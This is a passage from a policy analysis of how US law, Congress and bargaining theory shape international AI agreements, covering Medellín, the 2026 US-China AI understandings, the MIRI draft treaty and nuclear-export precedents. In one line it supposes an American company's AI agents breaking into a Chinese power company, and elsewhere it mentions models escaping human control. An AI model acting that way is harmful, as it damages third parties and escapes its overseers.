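The main case on whether a president can enforce an international duty at home arose from a death sentence in Texas. A Texas court sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for his part in the murder of two teenage girls in Houston in 1993. The police had never told him that he could ask his consulate for help, though a treaty required them to. Mexico took the United States to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2004 that American courts had to reconsider the cases of Medellín and 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush, who disagreed with the ruling but wanted to honour it, told the state courts to comply, and Texas refused.

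In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three, and Texas executed Medellín that August. Nobody disputed that the international ruling bound the United States. But the treaties behind it were not "self-executing", meaning that they were not law in American courts until Congress passed a statute to carry them out, and Congress had not done so. The Court also held that Bush could not make them domestic law himself, because that is a job for Congress. The Court put his order in the weakest of Justice Jackson's three groups, along with Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

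An AI treaty could fail in the same way. If it required outside tests before release but was not self-executing, a court would not stop an American developer from releasing an untested model, and a letter from the president would not change that.

Negotiators could try to write a self-executing treaty, but this would solve only part of the problem. When the Senate consents to a treaty, it often declares that the treaty is not self-executing. Courts also look for wording that gives judges a clear rule, which is hard to write for something as technical as testing. And lawyers generally agree that a treaty cannot by itself create a federal crime or appropriate money.

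### What Congress hears, and when

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 is meant to ensure that Congress learns about agreements it does not vote on. Amendments in 2022 extended it to significant non-binding instruments and required the State Department to report twice, in the month after officials finalise a text and again in the month after it takes effect. Each report must explain the legal authority for the agreement. The department must also tell Congress about any new law it expects to need to carry out the agreement, and publish most texts within 120 days after they take effect.

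The requirement to list new laws could be very useful for AI. If a president promised that American developers would report dangerous incidents, the department would have to tell Congress that no federal statute required those reports. The Cato Institute objects that Congress should have a say in such promises before officials make them.

The department's record is poor. *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, covers the 311 agreements and non-binding instruments that the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. The department reported 90 of them late, including 30% of the binding agreements and 25% of the non-binding instruments. One agreement concluded in early November 2024 didn't reach Congress until the end of March 2025. The department also missed the deadline for publication about half the time, and it spread texts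 and legal explanations over four web pages with no way to search them all.

Those figures cover only what the department reported. Duncan Hollis, a law professor who once worked in the department's treaty office, thinks the situation has worsened since the audit period ended. The publisher of Lawfare, a national security website, has sued over late and missing texts, and on 31 August a federal judge let most of the case proceed. Courts have often found that nobody has standing to sue over a president's foreign policy, but the judge reasoned that a publisher is injured when the government withholds information that a statute requires it to make public.

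The exemption for defence and intelligence is a larger gap. Legal scholars cited by the Cato Institute learned through a lawsuit that the Pentagon had identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements. Many are surely routine, but they could include an understanding on AI in weapons that most of Congress doesn't know about.

Late reporting has few consequences. Congress cut off funds for unreported agreements in 1988–89 and again in 2005–07, but only until the department sent the text. The Cato Institute suggests automatically blocking funds for any agreement reported late until Congress votes to release them. That would give officials a reason to meet the deadline for an AI agreement that needs funding, but it would have little effect on one that costs almost nothing, such as a promise to talk to China.

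### Do treaties last longer?

The best-known statistical evidence is a 2019 study by the legal scholar Julian Nyarko in the American Journal of International Law, which found that treaties lasted longer than executive agreements, even after allowing for differences such as subject matter. Nyarko used the State Department's lists of agreements in force to track thousands that the United States had made between 1982 and 2012. The study used survival analysis, which estimates the chance that an agreement in force one year will have ended by the next, and which can include agreements that were still in force when the study ended.

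An obvious objection is that presidents choose which form an agreement takes. A president who expects an agreement to last, and who has broad support for it, is more likely to spend months seeking the votes of 67 senators, and that agreement might have lasted just as long in another form. Statistical controls can account for an agreement's subject, but not very well for how much the president cared about it.

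If the objection is right, a president could not make a weakly supported agreement durable just by calling it a treaty, but the finding would still be useful to a foreign government. A president who takes an AI agreement to the Senate has shown that it matters and that many senators from both parties support it, which is a reason to trust it more. Most agreements in such data also cover routine matters such as tax or aid. An agreement that restrained one of the country's most valuable industries would face far more pressure.

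Making an agreement a treaty does not stop a determined president from leaving it either. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' notice before any withdrawal from the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other. President Trump announced the withdrawal in 2020 without giving that notice. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not restrict treaty withdrawal at all. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) finds no earlier case in which the executive publicly made this claim.

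In 2023, Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. It could put the same restriction in a statute approving an AI agreement. No court has tested the NATO law, and a judge might dismiss a challenge without deciding whether Congress can restrict withdrawal, because whoever sues has to show that the withdrawal harmed them personally. Brookings' *Congress's Control Over Treaty Exit* summarises a discussion in which two law professors suggested authorising the House or Senate to sue, and telling the other countries in advance that American law restricts withdrawal.

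The domestic statute may matter more than the form of the agreement. If Congress implemented an agreement with China by requiring outside testing, and a later president withdrew from the agreement, American developers would still have to get their models tested. The president could enforce the law weakly but would need Congress to repeal it. If legislators wanted the requirement to end with the agreement, they would have to write that into the statute.

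### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

None of the AI understandings that President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, reached in 2026 appears to bind either country in law.

The first followed Trump's visit to Beijing in May. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement gave no date or agenda. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China has seemed to treat such talks mainly as a way to stabilise relations, and the United States as a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

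The plan became more specific four months later. At talks in New York on 20 September, the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told reporters (quoted in LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026)). Xi then came to Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the two governments published matching texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. They had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which would next meet in November, and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI".

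The published texts do not require any notification. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he would rather not share its lead (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

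Even a modest incident channel would work better with help from Congress. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, the White House might first hear of it from Beijing. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting duty would largely fix this, though three days is a long time to wait if Chinese officials suspect a deliberate attack.

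The next step was a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Beforehand, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), his remarks did not make clear whether the incident channel was working yet. In Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed what those would be, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

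After the trip, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in major military operations. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, report that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. But no written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Xinhua's vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, with no mention of military decisions.

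This makes the November understanding the weakest of the three in form, although its subject is the most serious. Neither government has defined a "major" military operation or explained what counts as human involvement, so an officer who approves a list of 200 targets in ten seconds could count as involved. The closest precedent is narrower and clearer. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (Malay Mail (2026)).

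By early December neither government appeared to have announced a formal session of the dialogue or a working channel. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have been all that happened in November.

Congress may not receive a text of every step. If the September understanding counts as a significant non-binding instrument, the State Department had to report it by the end of October and, if it took effect on 25 September, must publish it by 23 January. The November understanding may not be subject to either duty. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Case-Zablocki Act expressly requires officials to write down oral agreements only when they are binding. The defence exemption might also apply, because the Pentagon would carry out the promise.

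Members of Congress can press for more under a rule that counts an instrument as significant if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee writes to the secretary of state about it. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this rule to ask about a deal to detain deported migrants in El Salvador, and the department later sent Congress the text. A similar letter about Shenzhen could at least establish whether a text exists.

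### A demanding case: the MIRI draft

An agreement that really restricted AI development would need far more from Congress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that believes superintelligence could kill everyone, published a draft of one in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely.

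The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor smaller ones down to 10^22. The ban starts at a hundredth of California's threshold, and Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twenty times as many operations as the ban would allow. Anyone with more AI chips than the equivalent of 16 H100s would have to keep them in a facility that the coalition's inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers and would need about two years at peak speed to perform 10^24 operations. The chip limit would therefore make a secret training run very slow, but it would also cover many universities and small companies. The draft would also restrict some AI research, because better methods could make it possible to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^24 operations.

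| Part of the draft | Why it needs a US statute | What a president could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | No existing law clearly lets an official forbid a company to train a model in the United States | Stop federal agencies from training models above the limit |
| Chip tracking | Export law doesn't cover chips that stay in the country | Track government-owned chips and tighten export licences |
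| Inspections | A private owner could refuse entry, and the Fourth Amendment limits searches without a warrant | Let inspectors into government data centres |
| Research limits | No law bans the research, and a ban on publishing it might breach the First Amendment even with a statute | Keep government laboratories from doing it |
| Penalties | Only Congress can create a federal crime | Prosecute breaches of existing laws, such as chip smuggling |
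| Money | The Constitution forbids spending that Congress has not approved | Lend staff within existing budgets |

A president who wanted to avoid Congress might try to stretch an older law, most likely the emergency powers over foreign transactions or the Defense Production Act, which Biden used in 2023 to make developers report large training runs. But a reporting requirement is much milder than a ban. A ban on training anything as large as GPT-4 would be one of the most expensive regulations in American history, and the Supreme Court expects clear authority from Congress before the executive decides a question that big.

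If a president signed the MIRI draft on the president's own authority and a developer in Texas then started a training run of 10^25 operations, the United States would be breaking a promise to China, but no official would have clear power to stop the run. The developer could turn inspectors away, and prosecutors would have no crime to charge it with. The agreement could not supply these powers, because under Medellín a president alone cannot turn an international duty into domestic law. The president might not even have had the power to sign, since the limits would also cover military models and the 1961 law requires a treaty or a statute for such limits.

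A treaty would give the promise a firmer legal basis, but it would leave most of the problems in the table unsolved. After winning the votes of 67 senators, the president would still need both houses to pass the ban, the inspections and the penalties, and to provide the money. If the House refused, the United States would have a treaty that it could not carry out. A congressional-executive agreement suits this case better because a single act could approve the agreement and change the law to match, though the president would probably struggle to win even 60 senators' votes for an agreement this sweeping.

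Whichever route the president chose, it would be safest to sign the agreement with a clause delaying its entry into force until both countries had passed the necessary laws. Congress would then vote before the agreement bound the United States, and the other government would know that a signature was not yet a commitment to stop training.

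## Do legislative conditions strengthen or weaken a negotiator?

A legislative condition can win a negotiator better terms, but only if the other government wants the deal, can accept the condition and believes the negotiator cannot escape it. A condition that is too strict prevents a deal, and one that the president can waive freely adds very little leverage.

### Two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game played at two tables. A president faces foreign leaders at one table and, at the other, the legislators, agencies, companies and interest groups that can block a deal. Both tables have to accept the same text, because if Congress changes a deal, the foreign government has to consider it again.

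A negotiator's win-set is the set of agreements that institutions at home would accept. They can reject an agreement without a formal vote. For example, if the president promised China a voluntary testing scheme and American developers refused to cooperate, their refusal would in effect reject the deal.

Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make a deal more likely. But a negotiator who could get almost anything accepted at home is easy to pressure into concessions, while one with a small win-set can refuse a demand by truthfully saying that Congress would reject it. In the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, for example, American officials reminded the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to approve the treaty.

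A negotiator's win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home, shrinks when the law requires a bigger majority or when people at home would lose little without an agreement. Disagreement at home can enlarge it. Suppose an AI agreement could rest either on inspecting data centres or on limiting chip sales. If 45% of legislators would accept only inspections, 45% only chip limits, and 10% either one, both versions could win 55% of the vote. If instead 90% would accept only inspections and 10% either one, Congress would be more united, but the president could offer only inspections.

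Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break a promise it could keep, from involuntary defection, in which the negotiator meant to keep the promise but can't get it accepted at home. Suppose a president promised China that American developers would report dangerous incidents. The defection would be voluntary if Congress had passed a reporting law and the president stopped enforcing it, and involuntary if Congress never passed the law.

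Chinese officials might struggle to tell whether a president broke a deal by choice or for lack of votes, since a president who had lost interest in the deal could blame Congress. The prospect of losing future deals gives a president a reason not to cheat, but it doesn't help one who lacks the votes. Passing the law before the negotiations would solve that problem. A legislature can therefore help both by refusing weak terms and by making sure that the country can keep its commitments.

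### Tied hands

The economist Thomas Schelling made the argument for a small win-set in 1960. In a passage that Putnam quotes, he wrote that a negotiator's power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions". Humphreys's *Strategic Ratification* quotes one of Schelling's examples, in which an executive negotiates under a statute that Congress clearly won't meet in time to change. The foreign government then has to treat the statute's limit as fixed. Schelling also warned that the limit could require more than the other side was able to concede, and the talks would then fail.

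A simple example shows both effects. The United States offers chips to another country in return for safety rules on that country's frontier models. The strictness of these rules runs from 0, which means no deal, to 100. The other government wants 20, but would accept up to 40 to get the chips. The president wants 50, but prefers any deal to none. The other government makes one offer, which the president can only accept or refuse.

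| US law | What the other government offers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No statute | 20, because the president will accept anything | 20 |
| No chips for rules below 30 | 30, the least that the law allows | 30 |
| No chips for rules below 45 | Nothing, because 45 is above its limit of 40 | No deal |
| Either floor, but the president can waive it | 20, because the president would sooner waive the floor than lose the deal | 20 |

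The statutory floor of 30 makes the president better off by taking away the choice to accept 20. Without the statute, the president might threaten to refuse 20, but the other government would know that this was a bluff.

If the president can waive the floor, a refusal to go below it becomes a bluff again. When the only alternative is no deal, the president will always prefer to waive, and the other government can work this out before it makes its offer. The waiver is still useful if Congress has set the floor too high, because it allows a deal at 20 where there would otherwise be none. Congress could keep some of both benefits by making the waiver harder to use. If a president had to defend each waiver in public and would do so only for a deal of at least 26, the other government would offer 26. If a waiver needed a vote in both houses, the president could no longer promise a waiver, and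 the floor would mostly hold.

Vague conditions can work like waivers. If the commerce secretary decided which countries had "comparable" laws, as under S. 4214, a foreign government that knew the secretary wanted to sell chips would not have to offer much.

A binding legislative condition helps the president most when the other side controls the agenda or the president badly needs a deal. If the president made the single offer, the president could ask for 40 and get it without any statute, so a floor of 30 would add nothing.

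In practice, Congress has to choose the floor without knowing the other government's limit. Suppose that limit is equally likely to be 25 or 40. A floor of 30 produces 30 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 15, which is worse than the 20 available without a statute. A floor of 25 produces 25 either way. So if Congress is unsure of the limit, it should choose a modest floor.

### Does the advantage appear in tests?

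Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, ran a laboratory experiment very close to this example. In each of 16 rounds, 288 students in Jena, Germany, divided 12 euros with a new partner. One student proposed a division and the other accepted or refused it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

In the ordinary version, the responder privately set the smallest share she would accept. In another version, she first announced a minimum that she could not later lower, much like a president bound by a statute. A selfish responder should then demand 10 euros, since that would leave the proposer with 2, the same as without a deal. In a third version, both students could commit at the same time.

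Responders used the power to commit. The minimums they announced averaged about 6.4 euros across the two versions with commitments, clearly more than the private minimums in the ordinary game. But nobody demanded 10 euros, and most asked for roughly half. By the late rounds, nearly every pair in both versions with commitments reached a deal, while pairs in the ordinary game still often failed to.

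This supports Schelling's basic argument, though the gain was much smaller than the theory predicts. The moderation may also explain why so few deals collapsed. A legislature might be less moderate, because its members answer to voters and can gain from publicly refusing a foreign government. The students also knew how much money there was to divide, whereas no one in Congress knows how much China would concede to get an AI agreement.

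In many older formal models, the legislature votes once and the game ends, so it matters only if it prefers no deal to the one on offer. Humphreys's model lets the legislature reject a deal and send the negotiators back for another round. He finds that a legislature can then help its negotiator even if it would prefer every possible deal to none.

Much of the effect comes from the legislature's patience. Suppose an American and a foreign negotiator are dividing a dollar, the foreign negotiator makes the first offer, and each values a dollar agreed in the next round at 90 cents today. The American gets about 47 cents. Now suppose Congress must also approve the deal, receives a small part of the American share, and values next round's dollar at 99 cents. By Humphreys' formula, the American side then gets about 91 cents, because the foreign government has to satisfy a much more patient party.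 Congress's vote would have no effect if Congress received no part of the American share.

Senators with six-year terms might well be more patient than a president who wants something to announce at a summit. But the result assumes that rejection reopens the talks, and a foreign government may not come back. It also assumes that Congress dislikes the present situation, but members who want no AI agreement with China would vote no.

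A legislature can also leave negotiators worse off. In one of Humphreys' examples, with impatient negotiators and issues that are hard to split, adding a legislature reduces their payoffs from 9 and 10 to 8.3 and 9.7. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) models two negotiators who both face limits at home. If everyone knows the limits, the negotiator with the much tighter one gets a better deal, as Schelling would expect. Otherwise, the effect can reverse, or delay can leave both worse off than if neither had been constrained. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) adds voters who choose whoever would bargain better in future. A hawkish leader may then reject a deal that would have helped both countries, and in extreme cases may accept a worse deal than a dove would have got.

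Evidence from real negotiations is harder to interpret. Meunier credits the European Union's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to the institutional limits on its negotiators. But the EU's very large market also gives its negotiators leverage.

### What a president pays at home

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) studies the domestic side of arms control negotiations. It presents a formal model of how the Senate approves arms control treaties and compares two pairs of similar agreements, with one agreement in each pair made under a Republican president and the other under a Democrat.

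In the model, most senators cannot judge whether a treaty is safe, and they know that a president who wants to cut weapons anyway might sign a bad one. They therefore look to a well-informed colleague, usually a more hawkish one, who can demand something from the president in return for an endorsement. Other senators still learn something from that endorsement, because the colleague would have demanded more to support a dangerous treaty.

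| Agreement | President | What the president gave at home | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon | Mostly weapons programmes that his administration wanted anyway | The Senate approved it 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | A defence budget increase of about 4%, up from 3% | Carter withdrew it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
| SORT, 2002 | George W. Bush | Very little | The Senate approved it with no votes against |
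| New START, 2010 | Obama | About $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons | The Senate approved it 71–26 |

Senator Sam Nunn asked Carter for increases of at least 4 to 5%. Obama first promised $80 billion, then added $4.1 billion after Republicans gained seats in the 2010 midterm elections. Not all of this was a concession, since he agreed that the weapons needed some modernisation.

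Four cases can't establish a general rule, and relations with Moscow were worse at the time of the Democrats' treaties. The study also doesn't test Schelling's argument, because Kreps and colleagues treat the foreign state's concession as fixed. Their model can show what a president must concede at home to win over a sceptical Senate, but not whether that scepticism helps the president get more abroad. They do point out that a president could use it that way, and that senators could still demand more after the signing.

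An AI agreement would probably create the same problem. A president who wanted to slow AI development in any case might sign a deal with China even if China was likely to cheat, so senators would want more reassurance. They could ask for military AI funding or tighter chip controls in return for their votes. A president who plainly wanted to go faster would need to offer less, because senators could take the decision to sign as evidence that the deal was safe.

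The political scientist Lisa Martin is more favourable to legislatures. In *Democratic Commitments* (2000), she argues that when a legislature regularly takes part in foreign policy, other countries have more reason to believe the government's promises, and cooperation becomes deeper and more stable. She finds this in both presidential and parliamentary systems. Part of her evidence is how well European countries put common market rules into national law. Denmark, where a parliamentary committee instructs ministers before they negotiate, had one of the best records.

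Martin's argument is more about involuntary defection than bargaining power, since a Danish minister who has parliament's approval before the talks is unlikely to lose the vote afterwards. Denmark may also have carried out European rules well for unrelated reasons, such as an efficient civil service, so the comparison doesn't prove that parliament made the difference.

### The senators' letter

On 23 September 2026, the day before a planned summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, 17 Democratic senators urged Trump to seek a formal AI safety agreement with China. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), their letter, led by Senator Chris Van Hollen, proposed common rules for testing advanced models, human control over autonomous systems, and technical ways to check compliance. The senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. They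 compared the task to arms control with the Soviet Union, in which two hostile powers agreed on verification.

The letter did little to constrain Trump. It takes 34 senators to block a treaty if all 100 vote, twice as many as signed, and Trump could make a non-binding deal without any of them. The senators were also asking for an agreement rather than threatening to reject one. If Chinese officials concluded anything from the letter, it was probably that a strict deal would have some support in the Senate. That makes a deal easier to reach, but it doesn't pressure China to concede more.

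Trump seemed to want less than the senators did. Mint reports that he had asked American companies weeks earlier not to slow down, and that before the summit he wrote about superintelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is". The summit produced a dialogue and plans for an incident channel.

Schelling's argument assumes a negotiator who would like stricter terms but can't get them. If the president in the worked example instead wanted 10 and preferred no deal to anything above 25, the two sides could settle between 10 and 20 without a statute. With a statutory floor of 30, the president would walk away. So a statute can stop a reluctant president from signing a weak agreement, but it can't produce a strong one.

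Concessions on other issues can also weaken a legislature's resistance. In Humphreys' model, if the legislature cares about something that its negotiator does not, the other side can win its approval with a small concession on that issue. At the September summit, China also promised to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. A senator from a coal state might accept weak AI terms in a package that includes such a promise. Congress could reduce this risk by voting on the AI terms separately.

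Members of Congress also disagree about what to demand. IANS notes that the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, was pressing Trump at the same time to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Both demands may be sensible, but they can conflict. If a statute unconditionally barred all chip sales to China, the president could not offer chips in return for safety rules. A ban that ended when China met stated conditions would keep that offer available.

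### An instruction to negotiate

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would set a negotiating aim for the whole executive. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says the bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

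A president could ignore the instruction, so the bill's domestic ban would probably affect a negotiation more. The ban would stop American developers from building superintelligence whether or not China stopped. This would largely remove China's fear that the United States might sign an agreement and then fail to pass the law needed to carry it out. But an American negotiator could no longer offer to stop in return for China stopping, or threaten to continue if China refused, because only Congress could lift the ban.

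Export controls would be the main leverage left. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips for military reasons, so threatening to do so would add little. Offering to relax the controls might give more leverage, but the bill's supporters and Schumer would probably dislike it.

### Regulating first

The 17 senators said talks with China should begin at the summit but should not hold up stronger safeguards at home. Their opponents worry that American rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up.

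Putnam's theory suggests a subtler drawback. If the United States restrains its developers anyway, China gets some of the safety benefit without signing anything, so it loses less if talks fail and its win-set shrinks. The US win-set shrinks too, because legislators who think the domestic law has dealt with the worst danger see less need for an agreement. Regulating first may therefore make the world safer if there is no treaty, but also make a treaty less likely.

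How much leverage the United States would lose depends on what China wants. If China mainly wants chips, it would not have made concessions to get an American testing law, so passing one gives up no leverage. If Chinese leaders are afraid of American superintelligence, a pause is worth a great deal to them, and Congress would be foolish to enact one without asking for something in return.

The 1978 Bonn economic summit offers some reassurance to those who want to act before the other side does. West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and President Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels. The Germans and Japanese acted more than six months before Carter did. He could have taken the benefit and done nothing, but he kept his promise. The comparison with AI is limited because West Germany and Japan were allies that already had Carter's word, whereas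 a Congress that regulated before any agreement would have no promise from China.

The Bonn summit also supports the case for negotiating early. Putnam argues that each policy agreed there had some support within the government that adopted it, but probably would not have gone ahead without the international deal. A president who wanted compulsory testing might likewise win over reluctant legislators by showing them that China would accept the same tests.

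Congress could now require incident reporting, secure storage of model weights and tests of whether models can help make weapons. These measures are worth having even if China does nothing, and they would let the United States carry out an agreement quickly. A pause in training would be a much greater sacrifice to make alone, so Congress could write a limit on training that takes effect only when China has adopted an equivalent one. If the president alone decided whether China had done so, Chinese negotiators could push for a lenient interpretation, as they could with a waiver. Requiring both houses to approve the president's finding would make that harder.

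### Bargaining with companies

The same reasoning applies when officials negotiate with AI developers. A company will accept a costly voluntary deal if it expects a law to cost more. Suppose a developer thinks a statute has a 60% chance of passing and would cost it $100 million a year. It should be willing to spend up to $60 million a year on a voluntary deal that would make the statute unnecessary. If the president promised a veto and the chance of passage fell to 5%, that limit would fall to $5 million.

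This suggests that the accord Trump signed with AI companies in September 2026 is backed by a fairly weak threat of legislation from Congress, because he prefers self-regulation and could veto a bill. Threats from elsewhere are stronger. States are already enforcing their own laws, and Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models after an export order took two of them off the market.

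Without such a threat, a company can drop a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders lists past pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards could not keep up, and says that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to back up its pledge. The companies would presumably reply that their safeguards have been adequate so far. Because each company judges for itself whether the condition has been met, an outsider can't easily show that it broke its pledge.

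The threat also has to be avoidable. If Congress will pass the statute whatever a company does, the company has no reason to offer anything. But legislators can't easily promise to hold back. Even if a committee chair agreed to drop a bill, the next chair could revive it, and California's legislature could pass its own version. The company faces the same risk of involuntary defection that a foreign government does, so it will probably offer less.

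Another difference between AI companies and foreign governments is that the companies also take part in the president's domestic negotiations. They can agree to a voluntary deal and then lobby against the law that backs it. If the lobbying succeeds, the deal may not last long.

Congress could keep the threat of a strict rule credible by passing the rule first and letting companies earn an exemption. For example, a statute could require government approval before any frontier release, but exempt developers that sign a binding agreement on testing, security and incident reports. A developer that broke its agreement would lose the exemption without Congress having to pass a new law. An official would have to approve each agreement, and might accept very weak terms to keep good relations with the industry. The statute would therefore need to set minimum terms that the official could not waive.

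## What happened when legislatures attached conditions to earlier agreements?

For more than fifty years, Congress has made trade and access to technology depend on how other countries behave. Some of its conditions changed what foreign governments did, while presidents got around others. In 1975, the Soviet Union cancelled a trade agreement rather than accept the terms Congress had added.

### Nuclear exports under section 123

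An American company can't sell a reactor to another country until the two governments have an agreement under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2025), a country without nuclear weapons must normally accept nine conditions. For example, it must open all its peaceful nuclear work to international inspectors and get American consent before it enriches American-supplied uranium, because the machines that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs.

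A president can waive any of the nine conditions, but the agreement then takes effect only if both houses approve it. An agreement that meets all nine takes effect after a 90-day review unless Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto.

No agreement now in force relies on such a waiver. India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, could not meet all the conditions, so President George W. Bush needed Congress to pass special laws in 2006 and 2008. This fits the bargaining theory, in which a condition mostly holds if waiving it requires a vote.

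Congress was less careful with a later condition, which concerned the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets international inspectors look for secret nuclear work at undeclared sites. The defence act for 2020 in effect required the protocol in new section 123 agreements, but a president could leave it out by sending Congress a report with reasons (Arms Control Association, 2026). Saudi Arabia had resisted the protocol through more than a decade of talks. The Trump administration sent the report in November 2025 and signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia without the protocol in July 2026.

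That agreement will take effect after 14 December unless both houses vote to stop it, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. The Senate may disapprove, but Jewish Insider's *Sen. Kennedy says he’ll oppose Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) reports that the House will probably not vote before the deadline. Supporters such as Senator John Cornyn say inspectors will still be able to see enough. Either way, submitting a report was much easier for the president than going through a vote would have been, and Saudi Arabia got easier terms by waiting.

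The Saudi deal may also weaken an older one. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates accepted the protocol and promised not to enrich uranium, which no statute required. Its agreement lets it ask for terms as good as any other Middle Eastern country receives.

Congress treated China differently, adding conditions after the two governments had signed. President Reagan submitted a nuclear agreement with China in July 1985. Some of China's promises not to help other countries build bombs were made only in conversation. The American ambassador reportedly wrote down his own understanding of Chinese policy, and Chinese officials nodded but would not sign it (Holt and Nikitin, *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, 2015).

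Congress approved the agreement but barred exports until a president certified, among other things, that the United States could effectively verify peaceful use. No president did so until Bill Clinton in January 1998. By then China had promised to stop helping Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and not to begin new nuclear projects in Iran, and these assurances led to Clinton's certification.

China appears to have made real concessions to get American technology, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to tie chip exports to Chinese safety practices. But Congress had also imposed sanctions after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, and China wanted better relations in general, so the certification rule may have been only part of the reason. The process also took more than 12 years, longer than the type of model behind today's chatbots has existed.

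Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act is more useful as a guide to writing waivers than as evidence that conditions on chips would work. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they have no settled way to determine whether a model might escape human control. A country that buys a reactor also needs fuel and parts for decades, which gives the supplier lasting influence. A chip keeps working even if relations with the supplier worsen, though its owner will want a faster one in a few years.

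### Jackson-Vanik and Soviet emigration

In 1972 the United States signed a trade agreement that promised the Soviet Union normal tariffs. That same year the Soviet Union began charging educated emigrants, many of them Jewish, a heavy tax. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to the Trade Act of 1974. The amendment denies normal trade status and government credits to communist and some formerly communist countries that restrict emigration.

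The president can waive the Jackson-Vanik amendment for a year at a time after reporting that a waiver would promote free emigration and that the other government has given assurances. Permanent normal trade relations require a new law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment and Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (2023).

President Ford signed the act on 3 January 1975, and the Soviet government cancelled the trade agreement within two weeks. People still disagree about whether the amendment helped the emigrants. The figures up to 1978 come from JTA's *Behind the Headlines Laws to Reduce Soviet Bars to Emigration Under Attack* (1979), and the 1990 figure comes from the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*.

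| Year | Jewish emigrants | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 12,877 | |
| 1973 | 34,933 | The House passed the amendment in December |
| 1974 | 20,695 | Congress finished the Trade Act in December |
| 1975 | 13,459 | Moscow cancelled the trade agreement |
| 1978 | 28,864 | Moscow was seeking American loans |
| 1990 | 213,042 | President George H. W. Bush granted a waiver in December |

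About two-thirds of the decline between 1973 and 1975 came in 1974, before the act became law. Soviet officials may have been reacting to the House vote or to something else, so it is unclear whether the amendment ended a quiet diplomacy that was working, as critics say.

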